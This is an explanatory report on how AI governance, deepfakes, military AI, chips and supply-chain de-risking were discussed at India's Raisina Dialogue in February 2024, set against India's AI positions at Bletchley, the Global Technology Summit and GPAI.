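# AI governance and technology security at the Raisina Dialogue 2024

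## The conference and India's AI policy before February 2024

The Raisina Dialogue is India's yearly conference on geopolitics and geoeconomics. It began in 2016 and takes its name from Raisina Hill, the seat of the Indian government in New Delhi. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, hosts it in partnership with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The ninth edition met in New Delhi from 21 to 23 February 2024. According to the High Commission of India, Canberra's *Raisina Dialogue 2024*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it and Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister of Greece, gave the keynote address. Artificial intelligence (AI) was one subject among many. The Indian government had set out its views on AI in the preceding months at three summits, one in Britain and two in New Delhi.

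Delegates go to the Raisina Dialogue to debate in public. The introduction to ORF (2024), a book of essays that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and ORF's president, Samir Saran, edited for the Dialogue's tenth year, calls the conference a "global public square" where people of every trade debate and disagree. Delegates negotiate no communiqué and adopt no binding text, so a minister who calls for AI regulation there does not commit any government to it. *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy* (2024), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of External Affairs, likewise lists Raisina among the "foreign policy outreach initiatives and conferences" that the ministry supports. Speakers' remarks are still on record, because ORF's *Media Advisory* admitted reporters to all public sessions and offered live streams of them.

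### The 2024 theme and the size of the conference

Chaturanga is an ancient Indian strategy game. As StratNews Global explained on the eve of the conference, players fight a battle with infantry, cavalry, chariots and elephants. ORF took the word as the theme of the whole 2024 edition and gave it the subtitle "Conflict, Contest, Cooperate, Create". It is easy to mistake for the name of a set of AI sessions, and it was never that. ORF sorted the programme under six thematic pillars:

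- "Tech Frontiers: Regulations and Realities", on technology and who should govern it
- "Peace with the Planet: Invest and Innovate", on climate policy and how to pay for it
- "War and Peace: Armouries and Asymmetries", on defence and the balance of power
- "Decolonising Multilateralism: Institutions and Inclusion", on the reform of world bodies
- "The Post-2030 Agenda: People and Progress", on development once the UN's present goals run out
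- "Defending Democracy: Society and Sovereignty", on the strains that democracies face in an election year

AI belonged mainly to the technology pillar. ORF's conference page, *Raisina Dialogue*, pairs AI with quantum computing under that pillar and raises the regulation of large technology companies. AI could also come up under war or democracy, where the organisers asked about new battlefields and election interference. The Diplomat's *Raisina 2024 Report* (2024) did not include AI among the three dominant themes it identified at the three-day conference. Those themes were military security, the Global South's push to reform world institutions, and geoeconomics, including "de-risking", which means reducing dependence on a rival country for key goods without ending trade with it. There were no speakers from China at the conference.

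Published figures for the size of the event differ, mostly because they were compiled at different times and counted different things. Two days before the opening, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2024) expected more than 2,500 participants from about 115 countries. During the conference, Lokmat Times (2024) carried an agency report of nearly 3,000 participants from 120 countries. Months later, in ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the organisers counted 3,300 participants, 1,184 of them women. They also counted 118 sessions and 293 speakers, of whom 126 (43%) were women. In his president's message in the same report, Saran gives the total number of participants as "over 3,600". ORF does not explain the gap, though attendance at the nine associated events Saran mentions might account for it. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes with a breakdown. The number of countries varies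 little between sources. *Diverging diplomatic messaging on Russia during the Raisina Dialogue 2024* (2024), from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, gives it as 118.

The Diplomat's reporter counted nearly 50 panel discussions. This is consistent with ORF's figure of 118 sessions, which includes the inaugural session, the valedictory address, ministerial addresses and other discussions as well as panels. The agency report also mentions roundtables and "Raisina Firesides".

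### India's position on AI, September 2023 to January 2024

India held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2023, and used it to promote two ideas that recur in its officials' later statements about AI. The first was digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and companies build their services. Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, is the best-known example. The second was India's claim to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific taken as a political group. At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation governance approach" to AI. *India's AI Strategy*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), treats that phrase as a statement of India's own policy.

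The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models could do severe harm if people misused them or if their developers lost control of them, a possibility known as frontier risk. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. India, the United States and China all endorsed it.

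The Bletchley Declaration describes the risks of AI in strong terms, but its remedies are weaker and do not oblige any signatory to pass a law. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, with cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of concern. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the governments assign developers of frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and say they should test and evaluate what they build. The governments also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and contain dangerous capabilities.

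Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy in India, spoke for the country at Bletchley. Mohanty and Sahu recount that he told the summit innovation should not get ahead of regulation. This was probably not a change of position for a government that had just endorsed "pro-innovation" governance. The harms he had in mind were toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation of the internet, and his remedy was to make online platforms legally accountable for harm to their users. Gateway House's *New Delhi’s quest for AI collaboration* (2023) quotes him as viewing AI, and technology in general, "through the prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability", which is the language of internet regulation. India's signature shows that its government accepted the declaration's account of frontier risk, but it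 is much weaker evidence that anyone in New Delhi was worried about losing control of advanced models.

The Global Technology Summit, which Carnegie India and the Ministry of External Affairs held in New Delhi from 4 to 6 December 2023, had a substantial AI track. Its programme, Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), lists sessions on almost every AI question that divided governments at the time. Abhishek Singh of MeitY joined officials from the United States, Britain and Germany and representatives of Google, Microsoft and Salesforce to discuss whether the world could converge on an approach to generative AI. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, an American AI company, sat on a panel about how differing national rules would affect the industry. Chandrasekhar had his own session, a conversation with Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment.

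The summit also covered critical technology, meaning technology that a state treats as vital to its security or economy, such as chips, AI and telecoms. Tarun Chhabra of the White House spoke on a panel about the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, a cooperation programme that India and the United States had launched in January 2023. Another panel discussed export controls, with American limits on AI chip sales to China as the leading example. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, gave an address on military uses of AI. India's foreign ministry was therefore already co-hosting debate on AI as a security matter eleven weeks before Raisina.

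Mohanty and Sahu wrote their essay to draw lessons from this summit, and Carnegie India published it on 22 February 2024, the second day of the Raisina Dialogue. They praise India's record of using technology for welfare, with DPI as the main example, and treat the shortages of computing power and Indian-language data as serious obstacles. They are more critical of India's rules, judging that the country had "openness, safety, trust and accountability" as principles but no coherent strategy for regulating AI. They cite deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI), which persisted despite the government's ad hoc advisories and legal threats. They call instead for technical guidance, a classification of AI systems by risk, and clear rules on who is liable when a system does harm.

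Mohanty and Sahu also expected India's light-touch approach to appeal to countries in the Global South, which in their view do not want the developed world's "obsession" with existential risk to hold them back. They name no country that had taken this position, so it is better read as the view of two well-placed analysts in India than as a finding about the developing world.

From 12 to 14 December, New Delhi hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body on AI policy founded in 2020. Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, counted 29 member countries, including the United States, France, Japan and India but not China. Modi told the delegates that AI was transformative and that it was up to them to make it transparent and trusted. He also warned that terrorists could use it as a weapon. NeGD's *Event Schedule* lists public sessions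 on international AI regulation, DPI and "Bridging the Global AI divide". The session that followed up on the Bletchley summit was by invitation only. The schedule lists Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his warnings about superintelligent machines, as a speaker on intellectual property.

Unlike Raisina, GPAI adopts texts. Its ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) on 13 December, though the document is dated 14 December. It has no list of signatories and is issued only in the name of "We, Ministers" of the partnership. The claim that all the members backed it comes from the press. PTI's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) describes the 29-member alliance's vote as unanimous. People often call the text the New Delhi Declaration, which can cause confusion because OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists a second declaration from New Delhi,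 adopted in July 2024.

The members mainly committed to continue working "within our respective jurisdictions" towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, through regulations, policies and standards "as appropriate", which leaves each government free to decide what is appropriate. The ministers listed the risks as misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. They noted the "rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems", but did not use the word "frontier" or list catastrophic harm or loss of control among their concerns. They mentioned Bletchley once, alongside statements by the G7 and the G20, as a step towards working together. Many of the same governments had signed both this document and the Bletchley declaration within six weeks, so the difference in emphasis owes more to the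 forum and its host than to any change in the technology.

The ministers were warmer towards developing countries, though hardly more specific. They backed India's plan, as chair of GPAI for 2024, to promote "collaborative AI" through projects that widen access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, within the limits of intellectual property and data protection law. They supported developing skills, infrastructure and ways of managing risk, "including among low and middle-income countries", and promised to seek new members, particularly among those countries. They also made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI's work. The text specifies no funding, amount of computing power or deadline.

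Chandrasekhar's account of the declaration went further than its wording. According to PTI, he told reporters that it sought to make AI and its benefits available to all countries, "including the Global South". The ministers never used that term and wrote instead of low and middle-income countries. PTI also reported a commitment to "drive a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". The ministers had promised much less than a framework. They pledged to make GPAI a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation and to work with the G20, the OECD and UN bodies. Outsiders could not easily compare the two versions at the time because, according to Gateway House, the text was still not public on 21 December.

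On 15 January 2024, five weeks before Raisina opened, Chandrasekhar (2024) restated the position for Indian readers in *Hon’able Minister of State Shri. Rajeev Chandrasekhar on governing AI*. He wrote that India would harness AI for good "rather than demonising" it, and that platforms should be legally accountable for safety and trust. Because AI and the internet cross borders, he argued, there "must be a global governance framework" for both. He also quoted Modi's promise that the nations of the Global South would not be the last to benefit.

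Most of the argument, however, was economic. Chandrasekhar put the digital economy at 11% of India's GDP, up from 4.5% in 2014, and expected it to reach 20% by 2026, with AI speeding its growth. To that end the government was designing a national programme called India-AI, which Mohanty and Sahu expected to cost more than a billion dollars.

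## Sessions on AI regulation, digital rights and development

For each of the six pillars, ORF published a short text with the questions it wanted the conference to take up. Under "Tech Frontiers: Regulations and Realities", ORF wrote that "usable and affordable" AI and other new technologies had disrupted entire sectors and "even threatened the stability of nation-states". It then asked, in substance:

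- How will technology affect political stability?
- How do political structures affect the pace of innovation and its adoption?
- Is the influence of private companies leading to a "digital dystopia"?
- What can financial technology and DPI do for development?

Most of these topics concern who holds power. ORF also mentioned a debate over regulating "tech giants" and over state sovereignty, which in practice means whether a government can enforce its own rules on companies based abroad. These were natural priorities for an Indian conference in early 2024. India had promoted digital public infrastructure during its G20 presidency, a general election was approaching, and American companies owned most of the big platforms where Indians would argue about it.

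ORF did not ask about AI models themselves, such as who should test them, what their developers owe the public, or what to do about a model with dangerous abilities. Its question about private power comes closest, but a company's power does not determine how dangerous its models are. ORF also did not ask whether governments might misuse technology against their own citizens, and its text mentions dystopia only in connection with private power.

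ORF's own researchers had been more precise eleven weeks earlier, in a special report of 6 December 2023. ORF (2023) asked whether governments should regulate AI as a whole or use by use, through each sector's rules. It also considered sorting risks into categories with rules for each, and regulating the separate layers of the AI "tech stack", roughly the chips, data, models and applications that make up a working system.

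Whether AI is regulated by sector or by layer affects which companies the rules reach. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, banking rules can make the bank answer for the result, but they may never apply to the company that built the underlying model. Regulation by layer could apply to that company directly. People debating "tech giants" can easily miss this distinction, because the same firm often builds the model, sells the application and runs the platform.

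### Two sessions on digital policy

The session closest to the pillar's theme was "Rights, Security and Innovation in the Digital Century". The participants were Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs; Louise Marie Hurel, a research fellow in the cyber programme of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank; and Trisha Ray, an associate director and resident fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Ray already had links with the host, ORF, which lists a talk she gave in June 2023 on cyber mercenaries, or hackers for hire, among its internal seminars.

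ORF's written summary, *Rights, Security and Innovation in the Digital Century* (2024), is two sentences long. According to the summary, countries, companies and citizens are all looking for a balance between the opportunities of digital innovation and the harm it could do, and the panel examined "different approaches to that balance". ORF does not mention AI or attribute remarks to any of the three speakers, so the summary does not show whether the French official defended European regulation or the cyber researcher discussed hacking. Of the three groups in the summary, only countries had an official representative on the list of speakers, and all three speakers worked for institutions in Europe or the United States.

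The other session was a conversation between Ashwini Vaishnaw and Virat Bhatia, managing director of Apple in India. Vaishnaw was the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, and so senior to Chandrasekhar. He was also minister for communications and for railways. The pairing is relevant to ORF's question about private influence, since it brought together the minister responsible for technology policy and an executive of one of the world's largest technology companies.

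ORF posted recordings of the Dialogue on YouTube, but its annual report includes only a photograph of the conversation. The caption gives the two men's names and offices, but no views on AI, chips or any other subject.

On 29 February, six days after the conference closed, Vaishnaw briefed reporters on the cabinet's approval of three semiconductor plants. Governance Now's *India’s Semiconductor Mission takes giant leap* (2024) put the total investment at nearly 1.26 trillion rupees, or about $15 billion, with two of the plants in Gujarat. The timing makes chips a plausible subject for a talk with Apple, but it is not evidence of what he told Bhatia.

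### Light regulation for AI, binding rules for platforms

Vaishnaw gave his views on regulation on other occasions. In 2023 he told parliament that the government did not plan to legislate on AI or regulate its growth, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *In Indian Election, AI Amplifies Political Reach but Magnifies Disinformation*. At an Indian Express newspaper event in the months before the 2024 election, however, he questioned "safe harbour", the legal immunity that social media platforms have for content posted by their users, Swarajya reported. He argued that the circumstances in which governments had granted that immunity had "changed" and that platforms should be more accountable.

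Vaishnaw said that social media had promised everyone a voice, whereas newspapers and broadcasters could shut out opinions they disliked. He argued that this promise carried a responsibility to know the law and the norms of society. He added that democracies around the world were worried about how social media affected their politics, especially after recent advances in AI.

India already had binding rules of this kind. In a written answer of 2 February 2024, published by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government cited the Information Technology Rules of 2021, amended in October 2022 and April 2023. Those rules place "specific legal obligations" on intermediaries (companies that carry content made by others), including the prompt removal of prohibited misinformation. The "hands-off" label therefore fits India's treatment of the companies that develop AI much better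 than its treatment of the companies that distribute its output.

There is a reasonable case for this division. Deepfakes do most of their damage as they spread, and platforms can remove them regardless of the software used to make them. A rule about harmful content does not need a legal definition of AI, and parliament does not have to rewrite it every time the models improve. Indian start-ups can build AI products without first applying for a licence. For a government mainly worried about misinformation, this was a fairly easy way to address it while pursuing fast growth in the digital economy.

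The usual objection, on free speech grounds, is that a company will tend to delete lawful posts when in doubt if it can be punished for leaving a post up but not for taking one down. The problem is worse before an election, when a disputed post may well criticize the government that wrote the rules. The objection was clearly relevant to a session with "rights" and "security" in its title, but ORF's summary does not record whether Verdier, Hurel or Ray raised it.

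Platform liability also applies only when somebody publishes something, a gap that matters more for frontier AI. If a person uses a model in private to plan a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon, platforms have nothing to remove. Testing by developers, which the Bletchley governments had called for, could reveal such dangers before release, but India had no law requiring it. MeitY did not turn to AI models themselves until March 2024, just after the conference.

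Whether light regulation was sensible therefore depends largely on which harm one expects to be worst. The Indian approach covers much of the problem if that harm is false content, but strict rules for platforms are nearly irrelevant if it is what a capable model can do by itself or help a person do.

### Deepfakes and elections

ORF put election interference under a different pillar, "Defending Democracy: Society and Sovereignty". In its questions for that pillar, ORF mentioned doubts that democracy could withstand "the pressure of a multi-truth world". It asked whether democracies could limit interference by "bad actors and non-democratic forces", and whether democracy could survive the "4IR" (fourth industrial revolution, a common name for the present wave of digital technology).

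This wording places the threat mostly outside ordinary democratic politics, with hostile states and other saboteurs. In the Indian election that followed, campaigns also used AI. As the title of its article suggests, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada treats wider political reach and more disinformation as two results of the same technology. This makes rules harder to draft, because a party that wants its rivals' deepfakes removed may also want to use synthetic audio and video of its own leaders.

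There was also little evidence of harm. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada found no reliable data on whether AI tools were disrupting the integrity of democratic processes. ORF's statement that new technology had already "threatened the stability of nation-states" was probably too strong, at least as a claim about AI. The lack of data weakens the case for treating election deepfakes as the most urgent AI problem, though it does not prove that they are harmless.

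It is hard to tell how much of this was discussed on stage. ORF's annual report names or pictures ten discussions from the Dialogue besides the inaugural session, and none has deepfakes, elections or AI in its title. "A Tapestry of Truths: Can the Two Hemispheres Agree?" seems to have been about relations between North and South rather than disinformation, which its title could also suggest, because its speakers worked mostly in diplomacy and included Jaishankar and his Dutch and Tanzanian counterparts.

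ORF held a roundtable called "Combatting Disinformation Online: EU and Indian Perspectives" on 21 February, the day the Dialogue opened. Its technology, economy and society programme organised it, while its strategic studies programme ran the Dialogue, and the annual report lists the two events separately. ORF names no speakers for the roundtable. It may have been one of the nine associated events that Saran mentions, but ORF does not say so.

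One of ORF's questions about democracy was whether conflict between "global norms and local practices" would cause a rift between Western and non-Western democracies. Such conflict can make common rules difficult, as in content regulation. Governments can agree that platforms must remove unlawful misinformation and still disagree about what is unlawful, since a post that breaks Indian rules may be protected speech in the United States. An agreement on testing whether AI models give help with weapons would run into this problem much less often, because few governments want to protect that kind of output.

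### Digital public infrastructure and the Global South

The fullest statement of the Global South argument connected with the 2024 Dialogue is in *Raisina Chronicles*, Jaishankar and Saran's (2024) anniversary volume. They open by arguing that a few countries and interests came to control globalisation at the expense of the many, while "extraordinary concentrations of manufacturing technology and capabilities" developed. In their account, those who hold this dominance now use every part of it as leverage, so societies worry about their supply chains and turn inward. Meanwhile, they write, the guardians of the old international order repeat "outdated mantras that lack credibility".

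The editors conclude from this that other countries need a bigger part in setting the agenda. They think India has something to offer these countries because many have similar development problems, so India's solutions can serve as "a template of action for others to adopt and adapt". Their examples include "Digital Delivery" and India's role as a supplier of medicines. They also warn that outsiders may press India to take positions against its interests by presenting those positions as "global norms or natural choices".

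The editors illustrate that warning with the Indo-Pacific and the war in Ukraine, not AI. Even so, the warning is in slight tension with Chandrasekhar's call, a month before the conference, for a global framework to govern AI and the internet. The two are compatible if India expects to help write the framework rather than adopt one already written in Washington, London or Brussels.

Technology regulation has a modest place in the book. Jaishankar and Saran write that most international forums serve "the first billion people of the world", while Raisina focuses on the next seven billion and gives food security as much prominence as "the battles between tech platforms". They seem to see disputes over platforms and competition law as established concerns of rich countries that should now share attention with other issues. Of the 21 essays written for the book, only one has a digital subject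 in its title, and no title mentions AI. The others deal mainly with bilateral ties, defence, development and the position of women.

The digital essay is "From the South, for the World: India's Digital Public Infrastructure", by Anirban Sarma, a deputy director at ORF. According to the ORF editors' introduction, Sarma argues that the India Stack, India's DPI, has revolutionised public services and has appeal beyond the Global South. He also credits India's G20 presidency with making DPI better known as a way to bring people into the financial system.

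Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is an appealing answer to the complaint about concentrated technology. A government that provides identity and payment systems as shared infrastructure does not have to leave them to a foreign platform, and small companies can build on these systems instead of creating their own. Other countries can copy the approach because much of it consists of software, standards and law.

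DPI is a weaker answer for AI. The most capable models need enormous computing power, which, unlike a payment standard, is scarce and expensive. A country could copy the India Stack in full and still have to rent its AI from an American or Chinese company. India itself was short of computing power, as Mohanty and Sahu had noted, and GPAI's promise to widen access to it came with no funding. DPI can help a government deliver AI services to its citizens and may produce useful training data, but it does little to change who owns the models.

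Shared identity and payment systems also raise a question of rights. They reduce dependence on private companies by giving the state a larger role, and a person whom the identity system fails to recognise can lose access to many services at once. ORF asked what DPI could do for development and what dangers private power posed, but it did not ask who should check the public operator.

ORF published a second volume for the conference, *Raisina Files 2024: The Call of This Century: Create and Cooperate*. Its title repeats "create" and "cooperate" from the Chaturanga subtitle but omits "conflict" and "contest". ORF's annual report lists only the volume's title, among the publications of February 2024, and gives no information about the views on AI in its essays.

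By 2026 the Dialogue had a panel specifically on fairness in AI, "Intelligence Bias: Equity, Inclusion and Growth in the Age of AI", which Acton (2026) reported on in *Raisina welcome to the machine*. He argues that the printing press favoured people who were literate and wealthy, that the internet enriched those who were already connected, and that AI, which he calls the most capital-intensive technology in history, could easily repeat the pattern. The panellists included Smriti Irani, a former Indian minister who had also spoken at the 2024 Dialogue, on a panel about women in boardrooms and global institutions.

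### Frontier risk

No written account of these sessions records a speaker discussing frontier AI risk. ORF did not include it in its questions for the technology and democracy pillars, and no session title in its annual report mentions it. In its text, ORF identifies political instability as the danger to states.

This is decent evidence of the organisers' priorities but a poor guide to what people said on stage. The annual report and the summary of the Verdier session together name eleven discussions, out of 118 sessions. A speaker could have discussed catastrophic risk for ten minutes in any of the others, or in the conversation between Vaishnaw and Bhatia, without either document mentioning it.

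The Bletchley governments applied the word "catastrophic" to frontier models, while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada quotes it in a warning about the "catastrophic risk" that deepfakes and disinformation pose to democracy and geopolitical stability. A minister who spoke of catastrophic AI risk in February 2024 could have meant either problem, and their remedies have little in common.

The Raisina Dialogue addressed AI governance and technology security more directly in 2026. According to The CSR Journal's *Global Leaders Convene at Raisina Dialogue 2026* (2026), that year's programme covered the risks of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), particularly their autonomy and cyber vulnerabilities. It also covered digital sovereignty, which had been central in 2024.

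## Sessions on military technology, chips and supply chains

The clearest published remarks on AI from the 2024 Dialogue came from a panel about war. "The New Wars: Policies, Practices, and Preparation" took place on 23 February, the last day, and Lisa Singh, chief executive of the Australia India Institute, moderated it. The speakers were:

- Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister
- General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff
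- Andrew Shearer, Australia's director-general of national intelligence
- Sujan Chinoy, head of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), an Indian defence think tank
- Jenna Ben-Yehuda, executive vice president of the Atlantic Council

Much of the discussion was about grey-zone conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war. In a note on the panel, the Australia India Institute also pointed to the blurred line between state and non-state actors and the growing role of emerging technologies.

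### Grey-zone conflict and military AI

Shearer's own agency, the Office of National Intelligence, reports in *Grey Zone Conflict* that he called informal warfare "as old as warfare itself" but thought its character was changing very fast. He said AI could affect misinformation and disinformation, and that such tools could have a strategic effect when a government combined them with traditional instruments of statecraft. He added that technology was giving non-state actors capabilities they had never had.

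AI-made propaganda adds most to the power of a state that already has an army and trade to use alongside it. Cheap technology, however, helps weaker groups, because a militia that could never build an air force can buy drones.

Shearer's remedies included more military-industrial production, better technology and safer supply chains. He also argued for "intelligence diplomacy", because governments that "share a common picture about the threat" are more likely to act together. He considered early warning especially important for Australia, which could no longer count on ten years' notice of a major conflict.

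Chauhan spoke mostly about China, often without naming it. ThePrint's *West believes in 'direct military action', East in 'timely military action'* (2024) reports that he contrasted a Western way of war, which aims at victory through direct action, with an "Oriental" one, which relies on timing and decisive positioning. He said grey-zone campaigns, such as those in the South China Sea and on India's northern borders, grow out of a historical dispute and may bring results only many years later.

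He also argued that the attacker in an informal war has many more options than the defender and many more targets to choose from. He wanted proactive defence, good intelligence, faster reactions and strong deterrence. In The Hindu's report, which India's defence research agency reprinted in DRDO's *Newspapers Clippings* (2024), Chauhan describes grey-zone warfare as military action below the threshold that would invite a response. An attacker who stays below that threshold does not expect retaliation, so threatening it will probably not deter him. Early detection looks more promising, and it depends on the coordination between agencies and friendly countries that Chauhan also called for.

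The Arunachal Times quotes him as saying that India was preparing for long-term challenges so as not to have "a technological kind of a deficiency", but it mentions no particular technology. It also reports his view that fighting information warfare takes a transnational effort across many agencies and disciplines.

The published accounts attribute no arguments to the other three speakers. Manohar Parrikar IDSA's *Amb Sujan R. Chinoy Speaks at Raisina Dialogue Session* (2024) records only that Chinoy took part. SP's Land Forces (2024) reports that, elsewhere in Delhi that day, Ollongren and India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, agreed to encourage more contact between their countries in the defence industry and semiconductors. Dutch views on chips matter because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

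*Challenges of securing the nation in the era of new wars* (Pande, 2024), written by a delegate, gives the broadest account of the panel's themes. Pande mixes what she heard with her own opinions and does not credit any point to a speaker, so her article is a better guide to the range of topics than to anyone's position. Her concerns about AI are that misinformation could influence military decisions and that armies could use facial recognition to target individual commanders. She counts natural language processing among AI's benefits.

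Pande also discusses public trust, arguing that non-state actors use social media to deepen divisions within a country and that governments should respond with transparency because informed citizens are better at recognising facts. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which trust and resilience went together. She also wants countries with shared interests to exchange more intelligence, but this can conflict with transparency. A government that exposes a forged recording may have to explain how it knows the recording is fake, and the ally that supplied the evidence may object.

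Military AI was therefore only a side topic on the panel. Speakers seem to have treated it mainly as a source of disinformation. None of these accounts mentions rules for autonomous weapons, human approval of strikes, or tests that a system should pass before an army uses it. Such questions were already familiar in New Delhi, where the UN's Izumi Nakamitsu had spoken on military AI in December. Chauhan addressed the subject directly at the 2026 Dialogue, where he said he expected AI and autonomous systems to be decisive in future conflicts, according to Lokmat Times' *AI, autonomous systems to play major role in future warfare* (2026).

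Admiral John Aquilino, commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that integrating unmanned systems was one of the next tasks for Indian and American forces, according to The Diplomat. He spoke on the same day as Chauhan, on a panel called "From the Aegean Sea to the South China Sea: Responding to Maritime Sieges", with the navy chiefs of India, France and Britain and the head of Australia's air force. Integrating them is harder than buying the same drones, because the two militaries also have to exchange data quickly and trust it.

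Aquilino thought they had made progress on that. The Hindu quoted him as saying that their ability to share information was "like never before", partly because of events on India's northern border. Earlier in the week India's defence secretary, Giridhar Aramane, had acknowledged quick intelligence support from the United States and called China a "bully". India's navy chief, Admiral R. Hari Kumar, told the maritime panel that modern military technology was becoming cheaper and easier to obtain, and that much of India's service economy depended on undersea cables. These cables are an obvious grey-zone target because it can be hard to prove who cut one.

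### De-risking and the CHIPS Act

Speakers on the geoeconomics panels discussed the same rivalry in terms of trade. The Diplomat reports that Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, warned against treating too much of the economy as a security question, because "an open world is a better world". He did not accept that China was a "systemic rival", but he agreed that competition with it was real, especially in science and technology.

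Bildt's view is harder to defend for chips than for low-risk goods such as furniture, because the same kinds of advanced chips serve both commercial AI and military systems, and an exporter cannot easily control how a buyer uses them. His warning is more convincing as a limit on how far the security argument should extend. So many products contain electronics that a government that treats every chip as strategic could justify restricting most of its trade.

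Theodore Bunzel of Lazard Geopolitical Advisory, part of an investment bank, said that the private sector was now central to decisions about de-risking. Governments can offer subsidies or impose controls, but companies choose where to build factories.

A few panellists, whom The Diplomat does not name, complained about American industrial policy. They wanted laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip production in the United States, to be more open to the rest of the world. Poorer countries have good reason to object, since they cannot match American subsidies and may lose factories to them. The American argument is that depending on a few plants in East Asia is dangerous, and that someone has to pay for alternatives. India could not object to subsidies in principle, because it was subsidising chip plants itself, including the ones Vaishnaw announced the following week.

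Jorge Quiroga, a former president of Bolivia, said of de-risking that Latin America's hearts were with Europe and the United States but "our pocketbooks are with China". He was dismayed at the West's retreat from open trade and found China more confident about signing agreements. Western governments that ask such countries to depend less on China will probably have to offer them market access in return.

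### ORF's plan for electronics

On the last day of the conference, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) released *The India opportunity* (2024), a detailed Indian plan for de-risking that Tripathi, Basrur and colleagues at ORF wrote with the consultancy PwC. The report starts from India's success with mobile phones. Production rose from 60 million phones in 2015 to 310 million in 2022, which made India the world's second-largest manufacturer. The report values India's electronics industry at $101 billion, with exports of $23.6 billion, including $11.1 billion of smartphones.

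India is weak in components. Its factories mostly assemble parts made abroad, and its imports of integrated circuits grew about ninefold between 2017 and 2023. Some component markets are extremely concentrated. China and South Korea together control about 77% of the market for display components, whereas OPEC, the oil exporters' group, controls about 30% of the oil market. The report also notes that a chip for a phone's wireless functions can cross borders as many as 70 times before it reaches a customer. An essay by the Observer Research Foundation (2024) in *Raisina Files 2024* gives the same figure and attributes this to chips being designed mostly in the West and produced mostly in the East.

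Raw materials are another problem. India has identified 30 critical minerals and depends fully or almost fully on imports for 15 of them. In July 2023 China imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and the controls briefly disrupted Indian electronics companies. India has the world's fifth-largest reserves of rare earths, at 6.9 million tonnes, but China has 44 million.

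Several obstacles are of India's own making. Its tariffs leave manufacturers with component bills 8–10% higher than in China or Vietnam. Transporting a premium phone to and from the plant costs about 80 cents in China and can cost $8 in India. PwC and ORF recommend, among other things, that India should:

- cut tariffs on smartphone parts to zero by the 2026–27 financial year
- extend its production subsidies to component sub-assemblies
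- help manufacturers reach agreements with foreign owners of intellectual property, instead of reinventing their technology
- exempt parts for research and prototypes from tax
- secure minerals through trade agreements and development finance
- invest in research on technologies with both civilian and military uses

PwC and ORF would let companies keep buying some Chinese parts while India makes alternatives cheaper, which is de-risking in the strict sense rather than a break with China. This is more realistic than a ban, since Indian assembly lines would have trouble running without those parts. The government's target of a $300 billion industry by 2026 is much less realistic, because output would have to triple in about two years.

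The plan would also do little for India's shortage of AI computing power. It is mostly about phones and consumer goods, and PwC and ORF expect India to keep importing complex components such as logic chips for now. AI processors are among the most advanced logic chips. They also suggest that India look to partnerships like the "Chip 4" alliance, an American-led grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Such partnerships could eventually ease the shortage.

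Later researchers have found much the same obstacles. In April 2025, Nandi wrote in *Building National Semiconductor Capabilities* that India still had "a long way to go" against competition from China and Southeast Asia. Bean lists gaps in infrastructure, complex regulation and a shortage of suitable workers in *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem*. Both have worked for ORF, so their agreement with its report is not fully independent.

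### The absence of Chinese speakers

No one from China responded in these sessions. The Diplomat called China's absence "impossible not to notice" and reported that the security and geoeconomics panels treated the country as a threat rather than an opportunity. Speakers from Russia and Iran appeared on a panel about the BRICS group of emerging economies, so the organisers had not limited the speakers to India's partners. But no member of Russia's executive attended, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs.

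The absence of Chinese speakers weakened the debate about rivalry because no one who might have defended China's motives was there to challenge claims about them. Chauhan could describe a Chinese way of war without a Chinese officer disputing it. A Chinese speaker might have presented China's controls on gallium and germanium as a response to American restrictions on chips, and the audience could then have asked whether each side's precautions were provoking the other's.

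China's absence matters more for shared rules. China is one of the two leading AI powers, and limits on autonomous weapons or standards for testing frontier models would be worth much less without it. Britain had brought China, India and the United States together at Bletchley less than four months earlier, so a meeting on AI with all three was possible.

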